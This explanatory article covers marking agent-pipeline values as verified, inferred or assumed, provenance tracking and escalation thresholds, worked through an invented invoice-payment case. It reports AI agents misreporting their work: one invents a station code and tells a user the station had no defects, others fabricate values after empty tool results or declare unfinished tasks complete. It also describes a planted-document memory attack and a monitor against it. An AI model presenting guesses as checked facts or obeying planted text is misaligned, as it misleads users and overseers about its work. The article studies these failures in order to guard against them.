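# Marking information as verified or inferred in AI agent pipelines, and setting confidence thresholds for escalation

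## What does it mean to mark a value as verified or inferred?

An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which language models and ordinary software read, decide, call tools and pass results on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a database search or a payment system. The model calls a tool by writing out the tool's name and the values the tool needs, such as an amount, a date or an account number.

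Marking a value as verified or inferred means recording with it, when a step produces it, whether the pipeline checked it against a record or the model filled it in because nothing better was available. Later steps and human reviewers can then avoid treating a guess as a checked fact.

Take a company that uses an agent to read supplier invoices and pay them (the company and its figures are invented). An invoice dated 2 November 2026 arrives from a packaging supplier. The agent reads the total from the document. It reads the bank account number as well, looks it up in the company's supplier register and finds a match. The invoice gives no due date. Earlier invoices from this supplier all allowed thirty days, and the model concludes that this one does too. The reading step then passes three values to the payment step, a transfer that engineers call a handoff:

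```
total:         4,820.00 EUR
bank account:  ending 0417
due date:      2 December 2026
```

These lines don't distinguish the date from the other two values, so a clerk who opened the record later would assume it was the supplier's own term. If the supplier had switched to fourteen-day terms in October, the payment would go out sixteen days late, and the clerk couldn't tell why from the record.

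### Why a guess looks like a checked value

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers pre-train a language model on very large amounts of data, then refine it for use in post-training. "Inference time" is when the finished model runs on new input and produces output. This use of "inference" is unrelated to the status label "inferred", which refers to drawing a conclusion. The model produces the invoice's total, account number and date at inference time, but only the date is labelled "inferred". Developers can't assign this label during training, because the invoice did not exist then. Newer models also write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, and a value guessed in one step can pass into the next like any other value.

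A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece from what is likely to follow, so a copied date and a guessed date come out of the same process in the same format. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied a related problem: a model that has a document in front of it may read a fact from the document or recall it from training, and the resulting text can be identical. They tested nine variants of open models on Wikipedia passages, half of them old enough to have been in the training data. Standard measures based on how likely the model finds the text hardly separated the two halves, scoring 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A comparison of the models' internal states with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95. Training therefore leaves a trace inside the model, but finding it requires access to the model's internals.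 The method also detects only whether a passage was in the training data, which does not establish where the model got a particular sentence.

Models are more likely to guess when the input has gaps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study of unclear user requests in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing required fields instead of asking for them. The proposed explanation is that training rewards models for predicting the next piece of text.

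### The bonding station with no defects

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, counted invented values in simulated factory software. The test made 72 tool calls, one for each of twelve analysis tools in six businesses, from aerospace to warehousing. The questions used everyday names such as "the bonding station", while the database used codes such as S4, so the model (Qwen3-32B) had to turn a name into an identifier. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model wrote one that did not exist in 31 of the 72 calls (43%). The invented identifiers were plausible for the industry, such as CNC-BAY-A for a machining station and TABLET-PRESS-1 for a pharmaceutical press. The identifier matched the database in only 14 calls, and three of those 14 were valid for a different one of the six businesses. When the tools accepted only identifiers from a list of valid ones, the model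 invented none.

The 43% figure comes from one model in the weakest possible set-up. Chethan concedes that a plain list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors, even without the richer factory description the paper proposes. *System 1 agents* (2026), by contrast, records no invented values in 1,807 calls by decider-4b, a small specialised model.

An invented identifier led an agent to misreport quality during the development of the factory software, in an incident separate from the 72-call test. A user asked for trends in non-conformance reports, the formal records of defective work, at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for station BOND-1, but no station had that code; the bonding station was S4. The query returned no rows and no error, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent and that it had found no defects. That week the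 bonding station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line.

It is unclear how often the 72-call test ended the same way. Chethan's text counts 27 empty results among the 31 invented identifiers, but the results table lists 27 empty results from valid queries as a separate group.

Empty results are easy to misread because nothing flags them as failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied when its tools returned nothing usable. Under a typical deployment prompt, the model never misrepresented what had happened when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned no usable value, the model asserted a value anyway, or gave a false reason for withholding one, in 3.5% to 45.3% of cases. The rate was highest when the word "redacted" replaced the value, and 8.1% when the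 result was empty.

### Verified, inferred, assumed

A status label is a mark on a value that records how far the pipeline has established it.

- **Verified**: the pipeline checked the value against a named source, by a named test, at a known time. The value may still be wrong.
- **Inferred**: the model concluded the value from other information, and nothing checked the value itself.
- **Assumed**: the information was missing, and a default or a guess filled the gap.

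Behind the label stands the value's provenance, the fuller record of where it came from and what the pipeline did to produce it. With both, the three values from the invoice look like this:

| Value | Content | Status | Basis | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,820.00 EUR | Verified | Same figure on the invoice; line items and tax add up to it | 3 Nov, 09:14 |
| Bank account | ending 0417 | Verified | Exact match in the supplier register | 3 Nov, 09:14 |
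| Due date | 2 December 2026 | Inferred | Invoice date plus thirty days, the term on earlier invoices | – |

The payment step can now check the date with the supplier, or pay early to be safe, without holding up anything else. The total counts as verified because a second operation compared it with the invoice; reading the figure alone would not have been enough. This check shows only that the total matches the invoice. Confirming that the company ordered 4,820 euros' worth of boxes would require checking the purchase order.

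If there had been no earlier invoices, software that could not leave the field empty might still have entered thirty days, and the date would be assumed. BOND-1 was also an assumed value, because the model had a name but no code, so it filled one in.

Checking a value against a source is worth little unless the source is independent of the value. The account number in a supplier's covering email may match the one on the invoice because the same person, possibly a fraudster, wrote both. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) counts two records in an agent's memory as independent only if each traces back to at least one accepted original source and they have none in common, so five summaries of one web page count as one source.

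Some designs use more labels. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts each claim in an agent's answer into six classes: direct tool output, inference, comparison, outside source, absence of results, and no evidence at all. Basu argues that a plain verified/unverified mark doesn't suit a claim like "Alice seems stressed about the project", drawn from her emails. Marking it "verified" would be wrong because no email says it, but rejecting it would also be wrong because it may be a fair reading. Basu also defines a separate type of error, "inference-as-fact", in which an agent presents an inference as though a tool had returned it. The unlabelled due date is an example.

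The factory incident exposes a weakness in the class for absent results. Basu's software confirms a claim of "nothing found" by checking that the tool returned zero results. The BOND-1 query did return zero results, so the claim would have passed. The error was in the identifier used in the query, so inputs need labels as much as outputs do, along with rules for combining those labels.

Official statistics have long used labels of this kind. When an agency fills in answers that survey respondents skipped, it has to let users see which ones it supplied. According to the US Census Bureau's *Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) Codebook Help*, nearly every variable in the data has a companion "status flag" with a code from 0 to 9. Code 1 marks an answer as the respondent gave it. Code 2 marks a value borrowed from a respondent with a similar background, code 3 a value deduced logically,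 and code 4 the output of a statistical model. Code 5 marks a preset value used when there is no suitable respondent to borrow from, which is close to "assumed". The remaining codes cover ranges, mixtures, computed variables and questions that did not apply. No code means "verified", because even code 1 records only what the respondent said. The Census Bureau's *Data Editing and Imputation* gives the example of a person who reports taking part in a benefit programme but whose income is too high for it. Users should check the flag before drawing conclusions, because the Bureau may have imputed the income. For computed earnings, the sample code in the Census Bureau's *2018 SIPP* documentation takes the cautious approach of treating the total as imputed if any input was.

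### Four questions that one label can blur

Four questions about a value are separate: where it came from, whether anything checked it, how probable it is, and whether anyone authorised its use. "Verified" sounds like general approval, so a reader may apply it to questions that the check didn't cover.

Even a value's origin is more complicated than it looks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. For example, a covering note that reads "prompt payment appreciated" might pull the model towards an earlier due date, though it isn't evidence for any particular date.

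Knowing where a value came from does not verify it. He and Yu point out that a cryptographic signature proves who sent a message, but not whether the sender was honest or accurate. Their scheme records these properties in separate fields, along with the period for which a claim is valid and the type of statement, such as an observation, someone else's report or a hypothesis.

Permission has its own field in that scheme, and one of their examples shows why. An agent reads an untrusted document containing a planted statement that the user prefers public disclosure, and the agent's memory software condenses this into the user's profile. In a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly," although the user never did. He and Yu are concerned with permission to disclose information, but payments raise the same issue. The total and the account on the packaging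 invoice can both be verified even though no manager has approved the payment, and a manager can approve it knowing that the due date is a guess.

### Why a status label is not a confidence score

People most often mistake the label for a statement of probability. Probability is what a confidence score is meant to express, as a number showing how likely a value or decision is to be correct. An inferred due date might be 99% likely to be right if the packaging supplier's last four hundred invoices all allowed thirty days. The supplier's bank account was verified on 3 November, but the payment leaves on 2 December. If the supplier closes the account on 20 November, the payment goes to a closed account, even though the label still correctly describes the check.

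In test data for agents, a value's source can be a weak guide to whether the value is correct. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sorted values in tool calls by where they could have come from: present in the text shown to the checking model, present only in earlier history, reformatted, taken from a documented default, or without any traceable source. In one collection, 77% of the default values were correct, against 75% of those visible in the text. In another, of financial queries, only 45% of the values without a source were correct, against 97.5% of the visible ones. These shares partly depend on how the collections' makers mixed correct and incorrect calls, so they don't indicate error rates in live use, but they do show that a label doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being correct.

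Software that treats a missing source as a sign of error will reject some correct values. Ma and colleagues had seven "judge" models accept or reject proposed values. In the first collection, where defaults were right about as often as visible values, every judge accepted correct defaults less often than correct visible values, by 14 to 51 percentage points.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for records of AI output, stores in each record the model's stated confidence, the confidence that the evidence supports and, where both exist, the difference between them. The label is a summary computed from signals like these, which stay in the record.

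Labels and confidence scores also lead to different actions. If a date is labeled as inferred, somebody can verify it by asking the supplier, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show what to check. A score lets the company set a threshold below which the agent escalates the case to a person or a stronger model instead of acting on its own. Where to set the threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Without scores, the company would have to send either every inferred due date to a clerk or none of them. It still needs the labels, because an agent relying only on scores could send 4,820 euros to an account number that was 97% likely to be right but that nobody had looked up.

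## How can software set the label when the value is produced?

Ordinary code can set the label instead of the language model, which may write "checked against the register" even if no check took place. The code logs everything the pipeline receives, looks for each new value in the log, and runs a test suited to that type of value.

### From log to label

The program that runs an agent passes every user message and tool result to the model, so it can save a copy of each with an identifier and a time. For the packaging supplier's invoice, the log might hold three entries:

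```
D1   invoice, full text                       3 Nov, 09:13
T1   supplier register, supplier's entry      3 Nov, 09:14
T2   archive search, earlier invoices         3 Nov, 09:14
```

The model must not be able to write to this log, or it could supply the evidence for its own guesses. Few designs seem to protect their logs from alteration. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of logs designed to reveal tampering in their survey of provenance in agents.

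Next the model emits a value, usually as a named argument of a tool call, and the code searches the log for it. Ma and colleagues set out exact search rules, which they used to sort values in test data. Their code first looks for the exact value in the logged text, including capitalization. A number must stand alone, so a search for 10 does not match 2010 or 10.5. A list matches only if each of its elements does. If the exact search fails, the code ignores capitalization and extra spaces, and treats different formats of the same date or number as equal. It then compares the value with any default in the tool's description. If nothing matches, the value has no source.

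The same text can appear in a log for unrelated reasons, so the company also has to decide which source counts for each field and which test the value must pass:

| Value | Source that counts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Total | This invoice | Same figure on the invoice; line items and tax add up to it within 0.01 EUR |
| Bank account | Supplier register | Exact match, ignoring spaces |
| Due date | This invoice, or the supplier's current contract | Same calendar date in any format |

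The words "30 days" do appear in the log, in the earlier invoices (T2), but those invoices set the terms for other deliveries. The date 2 December appears nowhere. The code therefore has nothing to test the due date against, and it writes this record:

```
total
  value:   4,820.00 EUR
  status:  verified
  source:  D1
  test:    figure found; recomputed sum differs by 0.00
  time:    3 Nov 2026, 09:14

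bank account
  value:   ending 0417
  status:  verified
  source:  T1
  test:    exact match
  time:    3 Nov 2026, 09:14

due date
  value:   2 December 2026
  status:  inferred
  source:  none for the date; inputs D1 and T2
  test:    none available
  time:    –
```

The software would label a value "assumed" if it has no source and equals the field's preset default. Code can't reliably distinguish a reasoned conclusion from a guess, so it will label an invented value "inferred" if the value doesn't match a default.

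The test should run before the agent acts on the value. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that when a tool received a wrong argument in a valid format, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the correct value. *StateMirror* (2026) describes software that lists the assumptions behind each of a coding agent's commands and, before the command runs, checks them against the files and tools that exist. One command gave the search tool the number 100 in place of a file name, and the software detected the error by looking for a file with that name. A similar lookup in the list of stations would have stopped the query for BOND-1.

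### Failed tests and missing tests

Software should treat a value that fails its test differently from a value that has no test. If the supplier register lists a different account number, the software should hold the invoice, because labelling the number "inferred" would let the payment continue. It can label the due date "inferred" and pass it on, because nothing contradicts that date.

Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* keeps the two cases apart. The pipeline belongs to an agent that answers financial questions, and it compares figures in the answers with company filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. (XBRL is the machine-readable format of those filings.) The software first turns a claim into a structured record of the company, accounting item, period, unit, business segment and value. It then retrieves the reference figure from the filing and compares the two,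 without a second pass by a language model. Each claim gets one of four verdicts:

- **Verified**: the figures agree within the tolerance.
- **Mismatch**: they differ by more, and the user sees the difference as a percentage.
- **Skipped**: the software could not make the comparison, for example because the filing or a required item was missing.
- **Not applicable**: the measure has no meaning for that company. Many banks, for instance, don't report current assets separately, so they have no current ratio.

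The tolerance is the larger of 0.01% of the expected value and 0.005. It allows a difference of 2.83 million dollars on a figure of 28.3 billion dollars. The fixed minimum matters more for ratios. If the software stores a gross margin of 44% as 0.44, a tolerance of 0.005 is half a percentage point, so an answer of 44.4% would count as verified.

So far, the checker handles only one accounting identity and two ratios, for the 2023 filings of Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and skips everything else. Under the identity, assets should equal liabilities plus equity. The checker reported a false mismatch of 0.2% for Tesla until the developers added a term for a class of outside ownership that counts as neither liabilities nor equity. The agent also has to list the claims to be checked, so a figure it leaves out gets no verdict.

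*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses four similar outcomes for mathematical claims a model makes while reasoning: holds, fails, not evaluable and timeout. An algebra program calculates both sides of an equation, substituting sample numbers for any variables, and checks whether the results match within a tolerance. Only "fails" interrupts the model. "Holds" means that the two sides matched for the numbers tried, which does not prove the claim.

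### Values that depend on other values

The agent calculated the due date from two inputs. The code can find the invoice date on the invoice, but the thirty-day term comes from the model's reading of earlier invoices. Two rules determine what label such a result gets and how long it keeps it:

- A result takes the weakest label among its inputs and the step that produced it.
- When the pipeline withdraws an input, it also withdraws everything that depends on it.

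The step that produces a value needs its own rank because a model can draw a doubtful conclusion from verified facts. A calculation by code ranks as verified, a model's conclusion as inferred, and a preset default as assumed. Adding thirty days to 2 November is exact arithmetic, but the resulting date is still inferred because the thirty-day term was inferred.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, write the first rule as a formula. Their monitor, PACT, checks whether untrusted text has determined a sensitive argument such as the recipient of an email. Every value carries a set of sources *O*, a trust level *τ* and a set of unresolved obligations *B*, meaning requirements that the value has yet to meet. When the software combines two values, it merges their tags:

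merge(⟨*O*₁, *τ*₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, *τ*₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩

The result keeps all the sources, the lower trust level and every open obligation. Only a certificate from a trusted procedure can raise the trust level, and only for one kind of argument and up to a fixed maximum. Written confirmation of 2 December from the packaging supplier would work much like such a certificate. The due date would become verified, while the general thirty-day term would stay inferred. PACT's levels rank kinds of source, from trusted constants down to external content, but the same rule works for status labels.

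He and Yu apply a similar restriction to an agent's memory. Their software can't record a claim as an observed event or an attributed report if the claim depends on an unverified input. They wrote 24 test cases by hand, 19 with statements the agent should not make and five with supported ones. With the full rules, the software released none of the 19 without qualification and kept all five supported statements. A simpler version that relied on source tags released 18 of the 19 unqualified. These cases test whether the code follows its rules, not how well the method works with a language model.

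The second rule applies if a clerk learns on 9 November that the supplier moved to fourteen-day terms in October. The software withdraws the thirty-day term, then follows the recorded links forward and withdraws the due date of 2 December, the payment scheduled for that day and the 4,820 euros in December's cash forecast. The total and the bank account keep their labels. The clerk then enters the new term from the contract, and the code adds fourteen days to the invoice date to get 16 November. The new due date counts as verified because both inputs and the calculation do.

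Withdrawing a value is different from declaring it false. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces this distinction to a 1985 theory of belief change by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in which "contraction" removes a belief without asserting its opposite. If the clerk had found only that the archive search returned another supplier's invoices, the thirty-day term would have lost its support but might still have been correct.

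### Truth maintenance and provenance semirings

Both rules are much older than language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that stores the justifications for each belief. When an assumption changes, the program uses those justifications to find the beliefs it has to revise. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) described a program that stores every set of assumptions sufficient to derive each conclusion, so it can immediately identify which conclusions still hold after a change.

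Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen applied a related idea to databases in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow some of the usual rules of arithmetic. The database attaches a symbol to every input record and carries the symbols through each query. It multiplies two records' symbols when a result needs both records and adds them when either would be enough.

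The due date can serve as an example if the company also holds a contract that states thirty days. Let *i* stand for the invoice date, *h* for the conclusion from earlier invoices and *c* for the contract. The date needs *i* together with either *h* or *c*:

due date = *i* × (*h* + *c*)

Software can turn this formula into a label by first giving each input a rank of 3 for verified, 2 for inferred, 1 for assumed or 0 for withdrawn. It then replaces multiplication with the minimum and addition with the maximum.

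| Situation | Calculation | Label of the due date |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and earlier invoices both stand | min(3, max(2, 3)) = 3 | Verified |
| Company withdraws the contract | min(3, max(2, 0)) = 2 | Inferred |
| Company withdraws both | min(3, max(0, 0)) = 0 | Withdrawn |

De Kleer's method would store the same information as two sets, {*i*, *h*} and {*i*, *c*}. Taking the maximum also prevents guesses from adding up, since two inferred inputs still give an inferred result. In this small example, setting an input to 0 and recalculating is enough to delete it. For databases in general, *PAGR* (2026) notes an extension of semirings that supports deletion through a form of subtraction.

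Following the links takes little computing time. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) handles the withdrawal of a premise in a conversation by searching recorded dependencies. The search doesn't call a model, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of records and links. In that design, however, a language model extracts the content of the records from the conversation, so if the model misses a link, an unsupported value will stay in place.

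The clerk's correction was also the easy case, because it cancelled the term explicitly. *TRACE* (2026) points out that software can apply an explicit withdrawal directly, but needs a further inference when new information only implies one. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary. *TRACE* first collects a broad set of possible conflicts, then checks each against the original observations and their order in time.

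### PROV-AGENT

All of this depends on a record of which values were used to produce which others. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard provides a general vocabulary for such records. Its three core classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Relations such as "used" and "was generated by" connect them.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover language models. It adds classes for the AI agent, each tool execution, each model call, the prompt, the response and the model's settings. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software records the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and responses in the same way, so neither record depends on the model's description of what it did.

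Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model explores the possible control decisions, a scoring routine rates them, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect every later layer. Souza and colleagues describe five queries for such a run:

- tracing a decision back to the first input data;
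- finding the options, the decision and the reasoning for a given layer;
- retrieving the prompt and response behind a surprising decision;
- finding the later steps that a decision influenced;
- locating the origin of faulty data and everything it reached.

The evaluation was preliminary. It demonstrated the queries on an imitation of the printer's workflow, while the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development.

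PROV-AGENT doesn't set status labels, and its links may be too coarse for withdrawing single values, because it connects a model's response to the whole prompt. If the invoice, the register entry and the earlier invoices were all in one prompt, all three output values would depend on all three documents, and withdrawing the thirty-day term would cast doubt on the bank account too. Wang and colleagues suggest marking such links as "candidates", meaning that a document may have contributed to a value but hasn't been shown to support it. A pipeline can also avoid the problem by giving the model separate tools for separate fields, so each call has few inputs.

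### What the records add when the answer is already right

In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested whether dependency records are useful even when an agent reaches the right outcome without them. The tests used MATRIX, a layer of ordinary code around a language model. MATRIX stores versions of policies and facts, the tasks that depend on them, and the evidence that each task is complete. When a policy changes, MATRIX marks the dependent work as out of date.

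Salas wrote the office cases for the main tests and ran them with Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft:

| Test | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action under company policy (15 runs) | Right action in 15; cited documents that did not apply in 6 | Right action in 15; cited such documents in 0 or 2, depending on the version |
| Approve a new vendor with one piece of evidence missing (3 runs) | Declared the work complete in 3 | Kept the task open in 3 |
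| Update six tasks after a policy change that affects one (3 runs) | Repeated 18 tasks | Repeated 3 tasks |
| Escalate when a required type of policy is missing (12 runs) | Escalated in 0 | Escalated in 12 |

In the first test, both methods had the same documents and the same instructions to reject drafts, expired waivers and narrow exceptions. The agents without MATRIX still cited a research note as authority for a decision about biometric data. One version of MATRIX added a separate step to judge which documents applied, but only when the model flagged a policy question. It cited no inapplicable documents. The other version ran this step every time and twice accepted an irrelevant exception. The two versions used 21 and 26 model calls respectively, compared with 15 without MATRIX, so some of the improvement may come from the extra calls.

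The vendor test is the most relevant to status labels. The model reviewed its own plan, which was complete, but then accepted its own unsupported statement that a privacy task was finished. MATRIX closed a task only after code had compared the evidence with a definition of completion. In a follow-up, MATRIX kept the failed attempt on record, requested the missing evidence and closed the case once a valid document arrived.

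In the policy-change test, the comparison agent was designed to repeat all its work, so both methods ended with up-to-date results. Using the records avoided fifteen repeated tasks across the three runs, but the test supplied notice of the change, so it didn't measure whether the software would have noticed it. Repeating the runs shows only how stable the results are for a handful of cases. The results demonstrate that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't provide error rates for real offices.

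### A match can point to the wrong source or the wrong use

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) studied agents that extract values from datasheets for electronic parts. Two fixed rules checked the log for runs in which the agent had skipped the document or the cross-check. They found all 50 failures the researchers had planted, while a comparison of the extracted values with the source text found none. The rules stopped working when the tools served a different datasheet. In one such run, Claude copied a row word for word from a motor driver's table as evidence for the operating temperature of an unrelated part. Claude had used its tools and quoted accurately, so the error would not have been visible in a log.

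The right document can also lack authority over a particular fact. In an example from *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a merchant writes the descriptive tags for a restaurant listing and uses them to claim a platform rating of 4.9, when the real rating is 3.9. Kariyappa and colleagues argue that the tags can't establish a rating even if the number happens to be true, because ratings belong to the platform. Similarly, an invoice can establish how much the supplier is asking for, but not which bank account the company has on file. The table of tests therefore accepts only the register for account numbers.

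Reference data can also contain errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* audited its task files and found that the answers stored as correct contradicted the question in 38% of the tasks it could verify. A supplier register that nobody has cleaned for years could have similar problems, and software will still label a value "verified" if it exactly matches an outdated entry.

Finally, a value may come from the right source but still be wrong for its purpose. In one of Ma and colleagues' collections, with tasks such as car rental, 338 values appeared in the full history but outside the text shown to the checking models. Of these, 59 were wrong for the argument they filled, though that share depends partly on how the collection mixes correct and incorrect calls. Similarly, if the packaging supplier charges 19% tax, its invoice also contains the net amount of 4,050.42 euros,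 and a plain text search would accept that figure as the total. Adding up the line items and tax exposes the mistake. *VeriFin* (2026) reduces this risk for financial claims by specifying the measure, period, unit, inputs and calculation used to check each figure.

### Correct values that match nothing

Under Ma and colleagues' search rules, 2,150 of the 7,428 correct values in the financial queries (29%) matched nothing in the log or the tool descriptions. Code would label these values "inferred", which fits the definition, but if a company sent every inferred value to a clerk, the clerk would spend much of their time checking correct ones.

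Differences in wording cause some failed matches. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared code with a language model on 744 checks of telephone conversations between agents and simulated callers. Reviewers of the disagreements found the code right in eight cases and the model right in seven. All the code's errors came from interpreting speech, where people can say the same amount in many ways. The model's errors included missed evidence and inconsistent verdicts.

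*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes an alternative to text matching, which is to find a small part of the document from which the model still gives the same answer. This method can locate the basis for a paraphrase, but it requires further model calls and fairly stable answers. In a test that ran 500 pairs of questions and texts fifty times each at the most predictable setting, the wording varied about 1% to 7% of the time, although the meaning stayed the same in more than 99% of outputs. Finding the passage also doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly.

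Some conclusions need judgement. *VeryTrace* (2026) recalculates the arithmetic steps in a model's reasoning with code, but uses another model to judge the assumptions and deductions. A pipeline that does this should record which kind of component made each judgement. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this distinction with four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. "Presumably" means the verdict came from a heuristic component instead of a fixed procedure. If a second model found the thirty-day term plausible, the due date would be "presumably" right under this scheme and should stay labelled as inferred in the invoice record.

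Strict rules can also reject good work because it is written in ways the rule writers did not foresee. Salas applied MATRIX's test for complete case files to 30 synthetic files prepared separately from the rules. AI reviewers judged 23 of the files incomplete and seven complete, but the test blocked all 30. After Salas added a step to recognise different terms for the same thing, the software still admitted only three of 20 complete files in a second set. The same kind of test had wrongly blocked none of the 120 runs on complete files that Salas had written alongside the rules.

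Fan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when PACT assigned provenance automatically. On 20 real tools, its source tags were correct 77.4% of the time, and in doubtful cases it defaulted to the more cautious tag. With perfect tags, PACT completed every harmless task in a set of small diagnostic tests. In a larger benchmark with automatic tags and the three strongest models, it blocked every attack, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. The two sets of tests differ, so faulty tags may not explain the whole gap.

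Loosening the rules carelessly creates the opposite error. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* describes a production system that searches the source for each quoted value but raises a flag only if the search tool breaks down, so a value passes even when the search finds no match. Code should therefore write "verified" only after a test has run and succeeded, and treat every other outcome as unverified. The company can then relax how it handles individual fields without changing what the labels mean. It might let an inferred due date through to the payment step but refuse any account number without a match in the register.

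## Can a model's own account of what it verified be trusted?

The cheapest way to label a value is to let the model do it. The developer adds two fields to the output format, one for the status and one for the source, and the model fills them in as it writes the value:

```
due date
  value:   2 December 2026
  status:  inferred
  source:  invoice date; thirty-day term on earlier invoices
```

This adds only a few words of output per value and needs no log search or table of tests. The model can probably also explain where some values came from when code can't match them to any text.

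However, the model generates the label by the same process as the value. It could have written "verified" and "supplier contract" in these fields, and the payment step would have accepted that record too. A company that relies on such labels needs to know how often they are wrong, and whether the errors are more often too cautious or not cautious enough.

### TRACER

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to name its sources while it writes. The model answers questions about images with the help of seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. For every sentence of its answer it also writes a record, which names a tool call, the part of that call's output that supports the sentence, and one of three relations:

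- **Quotation**: the sentence repeats what the tool returned.
- **Compression**: the sentence shortens a longer output without adding any reasoning.
- **Inference**: the sentence follows from combining, comparing or calculating with one or more outputs.

For the packaging supplier's invoice, "The total is 4,820.00 EUR" would be a quotation from the document, "Earlier invoices allowed thirty days" would be a compression of the archive search, and "Payment is due on 2 December" would be an inference from both. None of these three relations means "verified", because even quoting a figure doesn't check whether it is correct.

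A record is valid if the tool call took place, the cited evidence appears in its output, and the evidence supports the sentence in the way the record states. Code could check the first condition, and also the second when the evidence is text. In the evaluation, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked all three.

No suitable training data existed, so Yu and colleagues took existing runs of tool use and had another model write the records afterwards, with the correct answer in view. They dropped runs with a wrong answer or a malformed record. They also removed each piece of cited evidence in turn, and dropped the run if the answer and its record stayed the same without it. After a final check by a judge model, 14,183 of 23,655 runs remained. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first learned to imitate 10,470 of them. It then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in which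 it produced eight answers to each question and training favoured those with the higher reward:

reward = *A* × *T* × (1 + 0.5 × *C*)

*A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if every record is valid and 0 otherwise. *C* is the share of tool calls that at least one valid record cites. A correct answer with valid records that cite two of its three tool calls earns 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 1.33. If even one citation is invented, the answer earns zero.

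On 2,550 test questions, three versions of the model scored as follows:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with only valid records | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.94% | – | 4,949 |
| Tool use and source records | 73.56% | 77.53% | 4,034 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 93.61% | 3,486 |

Tool calls fell because the model stopped making calls whose results it didn't cite. In one example, the model had to find out when a motorcycle maker in a picture first entered racing. Before reinforcement learning, it called the text-recognition tool but cited the result in none of its records, and after training it skipped that call.

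Yu and colleagues also report that their model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 23.8 percentage points when both had the same tools. Most of that lead comes from training on similar questions, since the version trained on tool use alone was already 16.5 points ahead. The source records and reinforcement learning together account for the other 7.3 points.

Even after training aimed at this fault, about one answer in sixteen still had an invalid record. A general model with only a "source" field in its prompt has had no such training. The judge may also be lenient. When Yu and colleagues left *T* out of the reward, the judge's score fell only from 93.61% to 91.67%, but F1, a measure of agreement with the reference records (explained below), fell from 90.5% to 82.8%. The judge evidently accepted some records that pointed to different evidence from the reference records.

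Even a valid record shows only that the evidence supports the sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the record doesn't prove the model used that evidence to reach its answer.

### Asking again with only the cited passage

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* describes software that tests a cited passage by rerunning the same model with only that passage, instead of relying on a judge's opinion. The passage counts as "verifiable provenance" if the new answer is equivalent to the original.

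The paper applied this test to citations from three models, using five collections of 500 questions each. Each model received a document with numbered sentences, a question and the answer, and had to list the sentences that contributed to the answer. On average, the cited sentences reproduced the answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper concludes that roughly half of the citations fail, which overstates the failure rates for GPT-4o (26%) and GPT-4o mini (35%). These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. The tested models also chose their sources after the answer was complete, whereas TRACER's model names them sentence by sentence.

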